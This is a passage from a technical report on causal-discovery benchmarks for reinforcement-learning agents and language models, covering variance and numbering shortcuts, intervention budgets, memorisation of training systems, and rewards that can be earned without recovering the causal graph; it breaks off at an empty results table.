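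To test how much this matters, they wrote a deliberately simple method called *sortnregress*. It sorts the variables by variance, regresses each one on all those before it, and drops the weak links. On raw simulated data it did about as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM, two prominent methods that search for a graph by continuous optimisation. They then standardised the data, rescaling every variable to a variance of 1. Sorting by variance then gave a random order, so *sortnregress* did no better than guessing. NOTEARS and one version of GOLEM, which had done very well on the raw data, also became far worse. The other version of GOLEM improved but did not recover the true graph.

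An even cruder method, which drew an arrow from each variable to every variable with a higher variance, worked in non-linear systems. By one measure, it got an average of 7.7 intervention effects wrong on sparse random graphs, compared with 27.9 when the variables were ordered at random.

Changing the units of measurement can change the order of the variances, so a method that depends on that order may give a different graph when someone converts one variable from metres to yards. Variances may also be uninformative in real data. In a set of protein measurements, Reisach and colleagues found a varsortability of 0.57, which is close to chance.

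### How four samples can reveal variances

Reisach and colleagues studied algorithms that work with a thousand samples, whereas the agents in the five-variable experiment usually saw four. An agent can't estimate a variance well from four ordinary samples. But the conditional agent could ask to see a variable at 5, and its records would contain the same clue in another form. In the chain with both weights equal to 1, the average values would be these (an original calculation):

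| Variable seen at 5 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5 |

When A is at 5, B averages 5, but when B is at 5, A averages only 2.5, because B's own noise accounts for the other 2.5. The two responses differ by the same ratio as the two variances. The agent could therefore treat whichever variable responds less as the cause, and the noise in the records is too small to hide the difference. This would work in every episode with such a chain, however the variables were numbered.

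Whether to call this a shortcut depends on what the benchmark is for. Observations of a linear system with normally distributed noise fit several graphs only if the noise terms may have different variances. If the variances are equal, as they are here, the observations determine the graph, a result that Reisach and colleagues credit to Peters and Bühlmann (2014). An ideal learner that knew the generator would use this fact, but it would infer the wrong graph if someone rescaled the variables, and so would an agent that had learned to do the same.

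### What standardising leaves behind

Standardised data can still contain clues to causal direction, because rescaling does not affect correlations. In the same chain, the correlation is 0.71 between A and B and 0.82 between B and C, because noise makes up a smaller part of C's variance than of B's. Reisach and colleagues showed that one can guess a chain's direction with better than chance accuracy by choosing the direction in which the correlations tend to increase.

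A later remedy is to standardise each variable before it affects the next one. *Arrow* (Thompson, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which trains a network to infer causal graphs, does this in its data generator and cites Ormaniec and colleagues (2025) on the clues this avoids. If every noise term has variance 1 and every weight is 1, both correlations in the chain are then 0.71. The forward and reversed chains produce the same data, as they should if observation alone can't tell them apart. *Arrow*'s generator also puts the variables in a random order before it draws the arrows, and its network treats the variables alike whatever their position.

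Applying all this to the five-variable task would limit what the conditional agent could learn from observation. Suppose the quiz sets the middle variable of such a chain to −5. The agent has to know which neighbouring variables will fall too and which will stay near zero, and it could not learn this from observation alone. Some graphs would still be identifiable from observation, such as those where two independent causes share an effect. For the rest, the agent would need to intervene. The conditional agent's published lead in episodes of this kind must therefore have come from a regularity in the generator, such as the numbering, the equal noise or the small set of weights. This conclusion is also this report's own, and it does not affect the interventional agent, whose effect table does not depend on these regularities.

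### Changing one factor at a time

Some later benchmarks let designers choose what changes between training and testing. *CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) simulates a three-fingered robot that pushes, lifts and stacks blocks. Designers can set properties such as block mass and size, floor friction and goal position. Each property has two separate ranges. Floor friction, for example, runs from 0.3 to 0.6 in one and from 0.6 to 0.8 in the other. Designers can train an agent on the first range of every property, then test it with one property, or all of them, moved to the second.

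Ahmed and colleagues trained 180 agents with three standard algorithms and defined 12 test conditions for each task. In the block-pushing task, agents that always trained with the same starting position and goal coped with new starting positions but did badly with new goals. Agents that trained with varied goals handled new goals well. When everything varied at once in training, agents learned almost nothing, even after 100 million steps. An average over all conditions would have hidden these differences.

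These results provide little evidence about causal inference. The structure of the robot's world stays the same, and only quantities such as mass and friction change. The agents also had no memory of earlier steps and could not see the randomised properties, so they could hardly have experimented with a block to find out how heavy it was. They needed a way of moving that worked for both light and heavy blocks. Failure on heavier blocks would show that an agent lacked this skill, but an agent could succeed without working out the mass.

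*Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) makes the causal graph adjustable. In its chemistry environment, changing one object's colour can change the colours of others, following a graph that the designer chooses or generates at random. In its physics environment, heavy blocks can push lighter ones, and the designer decides whether a block's colour reveals its weight. The designer can separately vary the size of the graph, the number of arrows and the length of the causal chains.

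Ke and colleagues compared networks that predict what an action will do. Some had no built-in structure, while others represented each object separately. Modular networks, which learn directed relations between the objects, did best. On a measure of how well their predictions ten steps ahead picked out the true outcome, they scored over 90 with three blocks but only 50 with five. Graphs in which an action affects at most one other object were the easiest to learn, and long chains were much harder.

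In most of these comparisons, the networks were trained and tested on the same graph, so the results show how difficult that graph is to learn. Ke and colleagues also tested transfer to graphs similar but not identical to the training graph. Networks that represented objects separately did much better on these tests than those that did not. In the physics environment, most networks predicted fairly well but did only slightly better than random at moving the blocks into a target arrangement, especially when there were more blocks.

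A test can also change the situations an agent meets while keeping the rules the same. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies worlds in which causal arrows appear and disappear with the context, as when pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked. The agent seeks out states where it is unsure of the graph and tests its guesses by intervening. In unfamiliar states of a system with a fork-shaped graph and two noisy variables, it predicted 63.2% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57.8% for the best competing method. These results varied by about 14 and 10 points respectively, so the lead is uncertain. The agent was also not tested on a new family of graphs.

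### New graph families and new equations

The clearest recent evidence on new graph families comes from networks that learn to infer graphs from data. Researchers train such a network on many simulated datasets, each paired with its true graph, and the network then proposes a graph for a new dataset in one pass. These amortised learners resemble meta-trained agents because both go through slow training to produce a fast procedure for new systems. But amortised learners are trained on the correct graph instead of a reward, and the ones discussed here only observe systems and don't intervene on them.

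Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test Time Training for Supervised Causal Learning*, changed one part of the generator at a time. They mostly used AVICI, a well-known amortised learner. Its accuracy fell when the test systems had a different type of graph, noise or equation from the training systems, and it fell most when the equations were different. It also fell when AVICI had seen every type in training but not in the combinations used for the test.

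A version of AVICI trained on a wide variety of systems scored 97.8 on one familiar type of simulated data, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On the protein measurements mentioned earlier, it scored 62.3, below the 67.1 of PC, a much older method based on tests of independence. The protein data cover only 11 variables, and AVICI beat PC by 65.4 to 58.1 on simulated gene data designed to look realistic. Even so, AVICI's near-perfect score on new systems from a familiar generator was a poor guide to its performance on other data.

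Other results also suggest that new graphs are easier to handle than new equations. The network in *CauScale* (2026) performed well on clustered graphs, which were not in its training data, but was more sensitive to new noise and new equations. The one in *DAG-FM* (2026) outperformed its competitors on clustered graphs and on an unfamiliar type of equation, but that doesn't show whether its own accuracy dropped. Thompson and colleagues trained *Arrow* on more than 100 million simulated tasks and then tested it with new types of graph, equation and noise at once. It outperformed the other methods, but because all three changed together, the test can't show which change was hardest.

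If meta-trained agents are similar, Dasgupta and colleagues held out the part of the system that is easiest to generalise over. Their test was also milder than any of these, because the 12 held-out shapes came from the same family as the training graphs. Lampinen and colleagues went further by testing an arrow that had never occurred in training, but they kept the number of variables and the type of equation the same.

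A drop in the score is also hard to interpret. Deng and colleagues conclude that their networks memorise particular combinations and do not understand the separate parts. That may be right, but an ideal Bayesian learner would also do worse if its assumptions came from the wrong generator. Suppose an agent has trained only on linear systems and then meets a non-linear one, where a cause at 5 moves its effect to 30. It might correctly infer that there is an arrow but give it a weight of 6. When the quiz sets the cause to −5, the agent will predict −30, but the true value is 20. The agent has the right graph, but because its equation is wrong, its reward could be as low as that of an agent that has inferred nothing.

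## How the number of experiments and training episodes changes what is tested

A causal benchmark limits how many experiments an agent may run within an episode and how many episodes it trains on. With enough experiments, the agent can try everything and has little left to infer. It may also have already seen most of what the test contains if it trained on many episodes.

### How many experiments identify a graph

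Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments a researcher needs to find the causal graph of N variables. In each experiment, the researcher randomises one or more variables and observes the rest. Randomising A but not B shows whether an arrow runs from A to B, but not whether one runs from B to A. Randomising neither shows whether an arrow joins them, but not always its direction. Randomising both reveals nothing about the pair. The researcher may therefore need two experiments to determine how a pair is connected, one that randomises only A and another that randomises only B or neither.

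If each experiment randomises a single variable, N − 1 experiments are enough to find the causal structure among N variables. In the worst case, no strategy can use fewer, even if it chooses each experiment after seeing the last result. If the researcher can randomise several variables at once, the number falls to about log₂(N) + 1. The first experiment randomises half the variables, the next randomises half of each half, and so on until every pair has been separated in at least one experiment. For 100 variables, this takes 7 experiments instead of 99.

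These results assume no hidden common causes, no feedback, and enough data from each experiment to settle every question of independence. For systems with hidden variables, Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that N single-variable experiments always suffice. The experiment by Dasgupta and colleagues had four visible variables, so by this conjecture four experiments would be enough, and they allowed the agent four information steps. But each step gave the agent one noisy reading, whereas an experiment in the theorem is a whole randomised trial.

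### Four steps for four variables

Four steps per episode are just enough for an agent to fill in its whole effect table by setting each of the four visible variables once, in the same order every time, without using the results to choose what to set next. If the numbering always follows the causal order, as it apparently did, three steps are enough, because the last variable never affects the others and its row is always the same.

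An agent that chooses at random does much worse. It has a (3/4)⁴ chance, or about 32%, of missing any given variable on all four steps, and it covers all four variables in only 24 of the 256 possible sequences, or 9%. If it looks up its answers in an effect table, the table will sometimes have no row for the variable in the quiz. The agent can then avoid that variable but otherwise has to guess, which earns about zero on average. It therefore earns about 68% of what the same lookup rule would earn after a sweep.

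This calculation is original, and it affects one of Dasgupta and colleagues' conclusions. They found that agents that chose their own interventions earned more than agents given random ones, and inferred that the agents that chose their own made "tailored, non-random choices". But a sweep is also non-random without being tailored to anything. They report the rewards but not which interventions the agents chose, so coverage alone could explain the difference.

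In *CORE* (2024), agents that learned where to intervene recovered four-variable graphs better than agents that intervened at random, although the random agents still averaged only about 2.3 errors per graph. In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) trained a small language model to choose interventions for a separate learner, which already had the causal graph and only had to estimate the equations. They compared the trained policy with random choices and, more informatively, with a round-robin policy, which sets each variable in turn. In systems of 30 variables, the learner's total error was 1.95 with the trained policy, 5.79 with round-robin and 5.80 with random choices.

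The trained policy has a large advantage over coverage alone, but at each step it proposes four interventions and tries all of them on the real system, using a copy of the learner, before it picks one. If the budget in the comparison counts only the chosen intervention, the policy had about four times as much data to guide it. The experiment also can't show whether the policy helps to find a graph, because the graph was given.

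### Effects the agent has not seen

A smaller budget can make for a better test of causal learning, because the agent then has to infer effects it never observed. Suppose, for example, that the true graph is a chain A→B→C in which both weights are −1, and that neither the numbering nor the variances reveal the order. By observation alone, an agent can learn that B tends to be low when A or C is high, but it can't distinguish the chain from its Markov equivalents, which are the reversed chain and the fork in which B causes both A and C.

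The agent uses its one experiment to set A to 5. B falls and C rises, so only the original chain still fits. The quiz then sets B to −5 and asks which of the other two variables will be higher. The answer is C, which will be about 5 while A stays near 0. The effect table has no row for B, and the correlations suggest that both A and C will rise. To choose C reliably, the agent has to combine its experiment with its observations, or at least reason that B cannot affect A if A affects B.

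If the budget is too small, however, even an ideal learner will sometimes fail. With no experiments, all three graphs in this example remain possible, and if they are equally likely, choosing either A or C is right only two times in three. A low score would then reflect the lack of evidence. The agent may also be able to answer without knowing the whole graph. If it had set C instead of A, neither A nor B would have changed. Both the chain and the fork would still be possible, but C would be a correct answer in either case.

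Benchmark designers can set the budget by calculating how many steps a competent strategy needs. *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2024) does this for a game in which language models try out objects to find the rewarded feature, such as a colour. The models get as many steps as an optimal policy needs in the worst case. Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 matched or nearly matched the optimal policy when a single feature earned the reward, but most models fell well short of it when the reward required a combination of two features.

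In *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents have to find the direct causes of an outcome using a budget for observations and experiments. The default budget is five times the estimated cost of a competent strategy. With this budget, a hand-built statistical procedure found exactly the right causes in 299 of 300 trials, but with a fifth of it, the procedure did so in only 60 of 300.

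When Liu and colleagues multiplied one agent's budget by 125, its rate of exactly right answers rose from 17% to 78%. The agent improved by testing more candidate causes. Even with the largest budget, it ran a controlled experiment, varying one candidate while holding the others fixed, in only 15% of episodes. In a graph without intermediate variables, a candidate's total effect equals its direct effect, so an uncontrolled test is enough. Accordingly, uncontrolled tests accounted for 1% of errors in such graphs and 44% in graphs with intermediate variables.

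The larger budget therefore raised the score without much changing how the agent experimented. Some correct answers were also based on hardly any evidence. Of six models compared on the same 15 systems, the two weakest settled only 2% and 5% of the candidates, but still named exactly the right causes in 13% and 33% of episodes.

### A benchmark with a calculated budget

*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) combines a tight budget with several of the safeguards discussed earlier. Each system has four to seven variables, linear equations and normally distributed noise, with no hidden common causes. The software shuffles the variables' labels so that they don't reveal the causal order, and rejects systems in which effects nearly cancel. The agent receives 15 to 50 observations, then chooses its interventions, each of which returns 10 to 25 samples. It then submits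 a graph, but may leave the direction of an arrow open.

For each system, the software calculates the smallest set of single-variable interventions that would determine every causal direction that observation leaves unresolved. The budget is the size of this set plus zero, one or two extra interventions, depending on the difficulty level. An agent that doesn't know the graph may not find the smallest set on its first attempt, so even an ideal learner could run out of interventions at the levels with no extras.

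The scoring has three parts. The first compares the submission with what observation alone could establish, which is which pairs of variables are joined and which directions follow from the pattern of independences. The second compares it with the true graph, using directed-edge F1 and a count of errors. The third measures efficiency by dividing the smallest sufficient number of interventions by the number used, with a maximum of 100%.

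Deb and colleagues tested two language models, with and without statistical tools. They compared them with PC, the older method based on independence tests, which they extended with a simple rule for interventions. The rule sets the variable with the most undecided arrows and checks which of its neighbours move. Their random baseline draws a graph knowing only the number of variables. These are the averages over all levels, in per cent:

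| Method | Precision | Recall | Directed-edge F1 | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC with interventions | 66.9 | 32.8 | 42.7 | 89.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.0 | 29.6 | 31.7 | 97.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with tools | 46.0 | 22.7 | 28.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.3 | 19.3 | 22.9 | 92.7 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 48.0 | 13.3 | 18.8 | 100.0 |
| Random graph | 35.0 | 25.0 | 23.6 | – |

PC reported few arrows, but most were right. The language models without tools were wrong about nearly two thirds of the arrows they reported. But Sonnet beat PC on the two levels with the fewest samples, where independence tests are least reliable. It also scored 36.1% in a separate condition without interventions, so being able to experiment did not help it overall.

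GPT-5.4 did no better than random graphs, which score surprisingly well here because the true graphs are dense. Deb and colleagues call this density leakage. They find that a random graph scores roughly ρ/(1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the share of pairs joined by an arrow in the true graph. They present the formula as a fit to their measurements, but it can also be derived simply, though their paper doesn't do so. On average, the random graph joins half of all pairs and gets half the directions right, so its recall is 1/4. Each of its arrows has probability ρ of joining a pair that is also joined in the true graph, and then probability 1/2 of pointing the right way, so its precision is ρ/2. Combining 1/4 and ρ/2 into an F1 score gives exactly ρ/(1 + 2ρ).

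With five variables and six arrows, ρ is 0.6 and the formula gives 27%. The measured score is lower, about 24%, because the number of arrows varies between random graphs and the average of many F1 scores is lower than the F1 of the averages. When Deb and colleagues made the graphs sparser, the overall random score fell from 23.6% to 16.9%, and they plan to use sparser graphs in the next version.

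The perfect efficiency scores are misleading too, because an agent scores 100% if it uses no more interventions than the smallest sufficient set, even if it uses none. With statistical tools, the models ran more tests on the data they already had, intervened less and reported fewer arrows, so their perfect scores came from avoiding interventions. Any benchmark with a finite intervention budget, such as *CausaLab* (2026), needs a rule for agents that don't use all of it.

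Deb and colleagues describe their results more as an audit of the benchmark than as a verdict on language models. They used only eight systems per level, or 48 in all, which is enough to separate PC from the best language model (p = 0.025 for F1) but not to rank agents precisely. Another possible weakness, which they do not list, is that the variables' variances may reveal much of the causal order, since they give a single noise variance for each level and do not mention rescaling the data. A simple baseline like *sortnregress* would show how much this matters.

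### What ten million training steps can store

Dasgupta and colleagues trained each agent for ten million steps, or two million episodes of five steps each. They held out 408 of the 59,049 systems and trained on the other 58,641, so an agent met each training system about 34 times on average. This is a lower bound. They ran 1,024 environments in parallel, and if one step means a step in all of them, the average is nearer 35,000.

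The interventional agent's training was much less varied than one would expect from these numbers. The hidden variable's arrows do not appear in the effect table, so only the six possible arrows among the four visible variables matter. With three possible weights each, they give 3⁶ = 729 different tables. On average, the agent saw each table in at least 2,700 training episodes.

Each of these tables belongs to 81 systems, which differ only in the four arrows from the hidden variable. Keeping a table out of training required holding out all 81, so holding out 408 systems could have removed five tables at most. The other 724 must have appeared in training, unless some test graphs broke the generator's numbering. Holding out whole systems therefore did not prevent this agent from recalling familiar answers.

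This argument is also original, and it doesn't show that the network memorised the answers. With four quiz settings per table, the network would have had to memorise 2,916 cases, when it could have used a single rule of looking up a row and flipping its signs. But the test can't rule out memorisation for this agent. The test is more informative about the conditional agent, because the hidden variable's arrows change the averages that agent saw, so the test systems were new to it. Memorising would also have been harder in the six-variable version, which has 59,049 tables, though with the same number of steps an agent would have seen each one at least 28 times.

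Even without storing whole systems, a network trained on this many episodes can learn that every average response is a multiple of 5 and round its noisy readings accordingly. It can also learn which variables usually have effects, and so which experiments it can skip. This knowledge makes the inner loop efficient, but acquiring it took many training episodes in the outer loop.

The efficiency claims of Sauter and colleagues raise the same issue. Their agent made an average of 17 interventions in each three-variable system, while the methods they compared it with first received thousands of samples. The agent's graphs averaged 1.28 errors, compared with 2.50 for the best of the other methods. It kept its advantage when they limited the other methods to similar sample sizes. They acknowledge that their approach moves the computation into training. But the agent also trained on systems from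 the same generator as the test systems, with rewards based on the true graph, and the other methods had no such preparation.

Whether to count the training depends on the claim. If someone has a good simulator and thousands of new systems to analyse, the amount of training per system may be negligible. But the training matters to a claim that the agent needs less evidence than other methods, because it gave the agent knowledge of the generator. A fairer comparison would give the other methods that knowledge too, for example as the prior of a Bayesian learner.

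Sauter and colleagues also noticed that the trained agent never intervened on the second of the three variables, although it had done so earlier in training. They suspect that the mix of training systems caused this. But Eberhardt and colleagues showed that, for three variables without hidden causes, experiments on any two are enough to identify the causal structure. The omission could therefore be a shortcut or good experimental design. Shuffling the variables in every episode would help to decide which, since a habit tied to one position would no longer work.

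### Learning to experiment from recorded experiments

An agent may not need to experiment during training. Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent only to imitate records of an expert, who first set every variable in turn and then chose the best action for a given goal. They argue that this can work because the first stage is a fixed routine. An agent that copies the routine in a new system will get the information it needs, and then only has to generalise how the expert used that information.

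Performance fell sharply when the researchers removed the experiments from both training and testing, or replaced them with passive observation. The agent was therefore using what it learned during the episode, and regularities from training were not enough. But with five steps for five variables, the agent can again experiment on every variable, so the main task is a weak test of whether it can choose experiments.

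A harder version had ten variables, but only five mattered in any episode, and a cue told the agent which five. The agent learned to set each relevant variable exactly once, even for combinations it had never seen in training. Lampinen and colleagues call this adaptive experimentation, but the agent adapted to the cue and did not have to use earlier results to choose its next experiment.

The number of different graphs in training also matters, separately from the number of episodes. With 1,277 graphs, the agent earned close to the optimal reward on new causal links. With 428 it generalised less well, and with 195 it did poorly and got worse as training continued, a sign of overfitting. Millions of episodes, each with its own weights and noise, did not make up for a lack of variety in the graphs. The agent generalised better to new equations. After training on linear systems, it still earned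 over 75% of the optimal reward on non-linear ones.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward, after seeing four worked examples in which one of these properties was never the answer. It could generalise to the missing property if the examples included explanations or reasoning. It did worse when the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer, particularly when texture was the missing property. The expert always tested texture last, so in that case the examples included no experiments on texture and never more than one failure in a row.

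Later evidence is mixed. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier tests with a machine that lights up when certain objects are placed on it. In those tests, agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning learned the causal structures they had trained on but failed on held-out ones. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025), GPT-4o did worse with intervention results from another run than when it chose its own interventions. The second-hand results came without the written analysis behind each choice, which may explain the drop.

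Liu and colleagues came closest to testing whether a copied routine is enough to find the right causes. They gave a written five-step procedure for running controlled experiments to three models that had never run any. The models then ran between 2.7 and 4.5 such experiments per episode and found exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of episodes. GPT-6 Astra, which ran controlled experiments without instructions, reached 100%. But two other models that ran them without instructions reached only 60% and 53%, so running controlled experiments did not guarantee a correct answer.

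## Rewards that can be earned without recovering the mechanism

An agent can experiment well on a new system and still have no reason to work out its causal graph, because the reward depends on only a few of the system's features. Suppose that in the five-variable task, A affects B with weight −1, and B, C and D affect nothing. When the quiz sets A to −5, B averages 5. The weight from A to C could be −1, 0 or 1, which would put C at 5, 0 or −5, but choosing B earns 5 in every case. This weight makes no difference to the other quizzes either. An agent that never discovered an arrow from A to C would lose no reward, but a report that omitted the arrow would have a directed-edge F1 of only 0.67.

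The same reasoning shows how little an agent needs to know for the whole task. Assume again that the numbering follows the causal order. If the quiz sets the last visible variable, no other variable changes, so all the other choices are equally good. If it sets the third, only the last can change, so the best choice is either the last or an earlier one. If it sets the second, the best choice is the first variable or one of the two later ones. If it sets the first, the best choice is one of the three later ones. That gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations of best answers for 59,049 systems. An agent that knew only which of the 18 applied would earn the full average reward on every quiz. This count is this report's own, and it does not cover the counterfactual quiz, where the noise also matters.

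### Different mechanisms with the same reward

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents*, describe two systems that cannot be told apart by reward, because every policy earns the same reward in both. Each system has variables U and Y, which start at 0, and the reward is the value of Y. In one system, an action sets Y to 1 directly, while in the other, the action sets U to 1 and Y copies U.

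They also prove a limit for any two systems that produce the same learning data but differ in their answers to a share ρ of the test questions. Any method that answers from those data must have an error rate of at least ρ/2 in one of the systems. If the only question is which variable the action directly changes, ρ is 1, and no method can do better than a coin toss in both systems.

This limit applies to an agent that learns from reward alone. An agent that also sees U can distinguish the systems at once, because U stays at 0 in one and rises to 1 in the other. Agents in most causal benchmarks see the variables, so they often have the information they need, but the reward gives them no incentive to keep it. The difference matters only when something changes, such as when someone holds U at 0. The action then still works in the first system but not in the second.

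Designers of reinforcement-learning agents sometimes ignore such differences on purpose. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) argues that an agent with limited capacity should model only what it needs for planning. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if they lead to the same Bellman updates, which revise an agent's estimates of future reward. A value-equivalent model can be much simpler than the real environment without making the agent's plans worse.

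Such a model may be wrong about behaviour it was not built for. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) examines MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model. Throughout training, the model was most accurate about the agent's current policy. In two standard control tasks, models from early in training made large errors about the agent's later policies.

### The reward that trains an agent and the score that judges it

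During training, the reward changes an agent's weights, so it influences which experiments the agent learns to run. In a test with frozen weights, the score only measures what the agent does. Dasgupta and colleagues used the same quantity as the training reward and the test score, but a researcher could train an agent on quiz rewards and then score it on questions that training never rewarded.

The graph-finding agent of Sauter and colleagues lost a point for each error in its final graph but gained 0.1 for every intervention, so ten interventions were worth about as much as one correct arrow. The researchers added this bonus because it helped training, and they acknowledge that it makes the agent intervene more. The agent's average of 17 interventions per three-variable system therefore does not show how many it needed.

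An agent that earns reward while it experiments may have to give up some of that reward to learn the mechanism. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2025) studies agents that repeatedly choose an intervention and collect the resulting reward. A small version of the paper's example has four switches, all normally off. Turning on both A and B also turns on C and D. The agent can set two switches per round, and it earns a reward when A and B are both on. Turning on A and B earns the reward every time, but because all four switches are then on, the agent can't tell whether the reward depends on C and D. To find out, it would have to turn on C and D instead and earn nothing in that round.

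They prove that, for a class of such systems, an agent must keep giving up reward at a constant rate to identify the reward's direct causes as reliably as uniform experimentation does. They call their example deliberately degenerate. If switches sometimes changed by chance, the agent would get some of this information without giving up reward, and the conflict between earning reward and identifying its causes would be weaker. In their experiments, algorithms with no step for learning the graph lost as little as a twentieth of the reward that earlier methods lost.

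An agent may still need to learn some causal structure. According to *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits* (2024), an agent facing hidden confounders has to learn more than the direct causes of the reward to be sure of considering the best action, but it doesn't need the full causal graph.

The five-variable task avoids the conflict because its information steps don't reduce the reward, and AutumnBench avoids it because agents explore without any reward. When experiments don't reduce the reward, agents give up less to learn the mechanism, but the mechanism is no more useful for earning the final reward.

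### Predicting a crystal's frequency

*CausaLab*, published in May 2026, scores an agent's predictions and its causal model separately. Yang, Zhang and colleagues put language-model agents in a simulated laboratory where the properties of crystals follow a new structural causal model in each episode, with three to seven variables such as temperature, conductivity and resonance frequency. The agent receives some earlier measurements and can experiment on one crystal. It must then predict the resonance frequency of a second crystal, which follows the same equations but has different values. At each step the agent also writes its current causal graph and its equation for the frequency, and software compares these with the true ones.

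An intervention in *CausaLab* replaces only the constant term in a variable's equation, whereas the do-operation removes the arrows pointing into the variable. For example, if B = 20 + 2A and A is 10, then B is 40. The operation do(B=50) would set B to 50, but requesting 50 in *CausaLab* changes the equation to B = 50 + 2A, so B becomes 70.

In a linear system, the effects of several such shifts add up, because no intervention blocks another. An effect table would therefore give the right answer for combinations, and a quiz that shifted two variables at once could not expose an agent that relied on the table. This observation is this report's own and concerns a possible extension of the task, which currently is to predict the frequency from the second crystal's other properties.

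These are results for GPT-5.2-high, the strongest model tested, in systems of six variables:

| Evidence | Correct predictions | Precision | Recall | Directed-edge F1 | F1 for arrows into frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 measurements | 90% | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 20 measurements | 92% | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Up to 20 interventions | 82% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 5 measurements and up to 20 interventions | 80% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

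With measurements alone, the agent predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of systems while reporting less than a third of the arrows. Adding interventions to five measurements greatly improved the graph, but prediction accuracy fell to 80%. That drop may be due to chance, since it is a difference of 46 versus 40 correct answers if each condition had 50 systems, as in the main experiments.

The agent could predict the second crystal's frequency without knowing the whole graph because it could see all the crystal's other properties. It needed only the equation for the frequency, which it could find by fitting the earlier measurements. In the standard version, the frequency doesn't affect any other property, so a good fit recovers the causal coefficients even if the agent doesn't know how the other properties affect one another.

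Yang and colleagues also changed the systems in ways that affected prediction accuracy and graph F1 differently. When they let the frequency cause other properties, fewer arrows pointed into it and its equation became simpler. The accuracy of the smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then rose from 48% to 56% in four-variable systems and from 24% to 36% in six-variable ones, but its F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.61 and from 0.63 to 0.39, respectively. When they replaced the linear equations with quadratic ones in four-variable systems, accuracy halved to 24% while F1 fell only to 0.74, so the agent still recovered much of the graph but had the wrong equation.

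Accuracy also rose while F1 fell slightly when GPT-5-mini was given results from a sequence of interventions chosen to leave few possible graphs, instead of running its own experiments. With four variables, accuracy rose from 48% to 90% and F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.73; with six, accuracy rose from 24% to 44% and F1 fell from 0.63 to 0.57. Yang and colleagues conclude that supplied data help an agent fit the target equation but can't replace its own choice of experiments. Alternatively, the agent may have had less reason to think about the rest of the graph once it could make the prediction.

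GPT-5-mini used about half of its intervention budget whether it succeeded or failed, so running out of experiments was not its main problem. In failed runs, its final equation often contradicted measurements it had already made. Asking it to check its hypothesis against the data before answering raised its accuracy in four-variable systems from 48% to 60%. That gain is six systems in 50, so its size is uncertain.

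### Arrows that observation cannot settle

Nearly every arrow that GPT-5.2-high reported from observation was correct, and it found all the arrows into the frequency. Its instructions stated that other properties determine the frequency, which settled the direction of those arrows. For the remaining arrows, observation may leave several graphs possible, so the low F1 from observation may not reflect a gap between prediction and causal understanding, which is how Yang and colleagues interpret it.

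The report format accepts only directed arrows. An agent that knows two properties are linked but not which affects the other must either guess or leave out the link, which lowers recall. The agent may have left out such links out of caution, since its recall rose from 0.32 to 0.78 under the same instructions when it could also intervene. This interpretation is original to this report. To test it, designers could let agents report links with undecided directions and score the part of the graph that observation can establish, as the Active Causal Discovery Benchmark does.

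Calculating what an agent could have known is also difficult. In three-variable systems, GPT-5.2-high recovered every graph perfectly, although by Yang and colleagues' count its interventions left an average of 1.48 graphs possible. It may have guessed well, or it may have used information left out of the count, since linear equations without noise can reveal more than the pattern of independences does.

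### Repairing a system whose true objective is hidden

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) has since given newer models a harder test, in which they must repair a failing production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre. Each system has about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals, and a hidden cause has lowered its output. The agent can run up to 15 experiments, each on 400 units, and can analyse the results with code. It then recommends a fix and gives a causal account of the problem. The names and units are realistic, but the software assigns the causal roles at random, so knowledge of greenhouses or data centres won't reveal the answer.

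In one greenhouse, irrigation runs at 12.1 pulses a day when the best setting is 25.6. This causes a hidden nutrient problem, which damages the leaves and reduces the yield. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield only because of a hidden confounder, the planting cohort. Correcting the irrigation raises the yield from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square metre a week.

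The agent never sees the true objective, only a reported outcome that usually tracks it. The software simulates a recommended fix and scores its improvement to the true objective as a fraction of the improvement from the best fix the software can find. A fix passes if it scores at least 90%. In the greenhouse, if yield is the objective, a fix must raise it to about 1,005 grams to pass.

In a separate check of its causal account, the agent must name a signal that tracks the hidden cause, list the signals that correlate with the outcome only through a confounder, and say whether each effective control helps or harms. It passes if its average score over these items is at least 0.8. Passing is easier than achieving a high directed-edge F1 because the check covers the facts most relevant to a repair and doesn't require the full graph.

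Chen and colleagues built nine causal structures, each of which defeats a different fix chosen from correlations without testing. These are the percentages of systems that three leading models fixed:

| Structure | What makes it difficult | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
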